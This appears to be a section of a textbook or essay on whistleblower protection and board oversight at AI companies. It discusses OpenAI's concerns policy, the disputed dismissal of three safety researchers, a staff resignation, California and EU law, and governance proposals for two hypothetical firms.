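OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers concerns about misuse and about the models' own behaviour. It bans retaliation, allows anonymous reports and lets employees contact regulators or Congress without telling the company first. But the Compliance team reviews safety concerns and decides, with subject experts, whether to send them to senior leaders or to the board's committee "as appropriate". A concern that managers have already considered may go no further. The company also sets deadlines for misconduct complaints (an acknowledgement within two business days and normally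 an update within 30) but none for safety concerns.

OpenAI's reason for the softer process is that safety disagreements often have no guilty party, and experts can settle many of them by talking. This is fair, but the process still lets part of management decide what the directors hear about management's decisions. OpenAI could keep the informal process and send the committee a monthly list of every concern, with a line on how each one ended.

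The dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a case. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that examined the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissals on 1 October. A week later, the three researchers published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's committee and two other oversight groups.

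| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Korbak said he was told it was how he communicated with METR; Wang said it was access to an executive's email | A pattern of breaking clear rules on sensitive information |
| Conduct | They worked within their jobs and the norms of the time | An investigation found violations and a "breach of trust" |
| Connection with safety | Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |
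| Effect on colleagues | Others are now afraid to speak | The work requires a high degree of trust |

Each side's story has gaps. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a number of violations by the three researchers. It didn't connect the violations with METR, and it gave no details, though it may have had good reasons, such as the privacy of the people involved. The researchers were more specific. Wang, for example, said the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, that she had asked the IT staff to remove that access, and that she had reported opening a sensitive message within minutes of doing so. But the researchers were defending their reputations, and they may not have known everything the investigators found.

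OpenAI's rules make such a dispute likely. The policy protects an employee who raises a safety concern in good faith, but it also lists mishandling restricted data and unauthorised disclosure as misconduct. One message to an outside evaluator could fall under both. According to the letter, staff were still developing the internal rules during the Hugging Face investigation. If that is right, an employee might not have known whether a message was protected or counted as misconduct until after sending it.

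Under the same policy, an internal team such as Compliance or Security normally investigates, then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". So even after a scrupulous investigation, an outsider would be unsure whether the three researchers were fired for betraying a confidence or for annoying an executive. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since METR published its own findings on the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had chosen METR and decided what METR could see. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict outside auditors, and asked it to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's.

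OpenAI could check whether staff have become afraid to raise concerns by tracking how many they raise and how many of those are anonymous. If the total fell from 40 a quarter before October to 15 afterwards, staff might have fewer concerns or be more afraid to report them. If the total stayed at 40 but anonymous reports rose from 10 to 30, fear would be the more likely explanation. The board's committee should see both figures, broken down by department.

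### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. In three and a half years there, he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety and security. Press reports didn't connect his departure with the three dismissals.

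If Robinson is right, a new committee or auditor might change very little, because people who are always hurrying towards the next launch will treat an audit as one more form to complete. The history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly supports him, since its old outlook survived the reorganisation. But a formal check can still give an employee who dislikes the culture someone to appeal to, such as a director who has promised to hear her. Over several years, the results of such appeals may change what her colleagues think is normal.

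Resigning is also a check, in a way, and management can't forbid it. But the company loses somebody who understood the problem, the public mostly hears from that person once, and only people with savings can afford to resign.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

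The list of recipients doesn't include the press or private evaluators such as METR. An employee who takes a concern to METR without permission can't rely on this law, even if METR would understand the danger better than a government lawyer. European law goes somewhat further and, according to OpenAI's policy, can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act in time or when the public is in imminent danger.

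Whistleblower laws only partly protect staff who work on misuse. An analyst may find that her company tolerates a fraudulent customer, but this doesn't meet California's definition of a catastrophe. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but a company that decides not to call the police about a threatening user often breaks no law. Federal securities law protects staff of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's employees therefore gained some protection when the company listed its shares, for example if they reported a belief that it had misled investors about the scale of misuse.

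In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, cites the OpenAI dismissals as evidence against leaving these matters to the companies. A single disputed case can't establish that, but the gap in protection for misuse staff exists whichever side was right. A legislature could close much of it by protecting any employee who tells a public authority about a serious danger to life or a large fraud, whether or not the company's response was illegal.

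### Checks for the two invented companies

At the company with 5,000 staff, a board committee already oversees the misuse unit. The company should pay the committee's members a fixed cash fee and give them two investigators of their own. It should also write the committee's powers into the company's charter, so that management can't change them without a shareholder vote. The chief audit executive would report to the committee, and an outside auditor would serve a single three-year term.

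The company also needs a rule for dismissals. If managers want to dismiss somebody who has raised a safety or misuse concern in the past year, they can suspend the person's access at once but keep them on full pay. A lawyer who works only for the committee then has ten days to read the evidence, hear the employee and decide whether the company would have dismissed someone who had raised no concern. If the lawyer decides it would not have, the committee rules on the dismissal. This protects the company's secrets from a real leaker and gives an honest employee a hearing before colleagues start guessing. The company would also be able to say who examined the evidence, which is more convincing than just saying it was examined.

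The company with 150 staff can't afford all this. It could pay an outside reviewer for ten days a year, at perhaps $2,000 a day, to read 100 closed cases and speak privately with each of the three misuse specialists. The director who doesn't work for the company would choose the reviewer and receive the report. The specialists would have that director's phone number, and the lead's contract would entitle her to a year's pay if the chief executive dismissed her without the director's agreement. The chief executive could still dismiss her, but the company would have to pay her and the chief executive would have to explain the cost to the investors.
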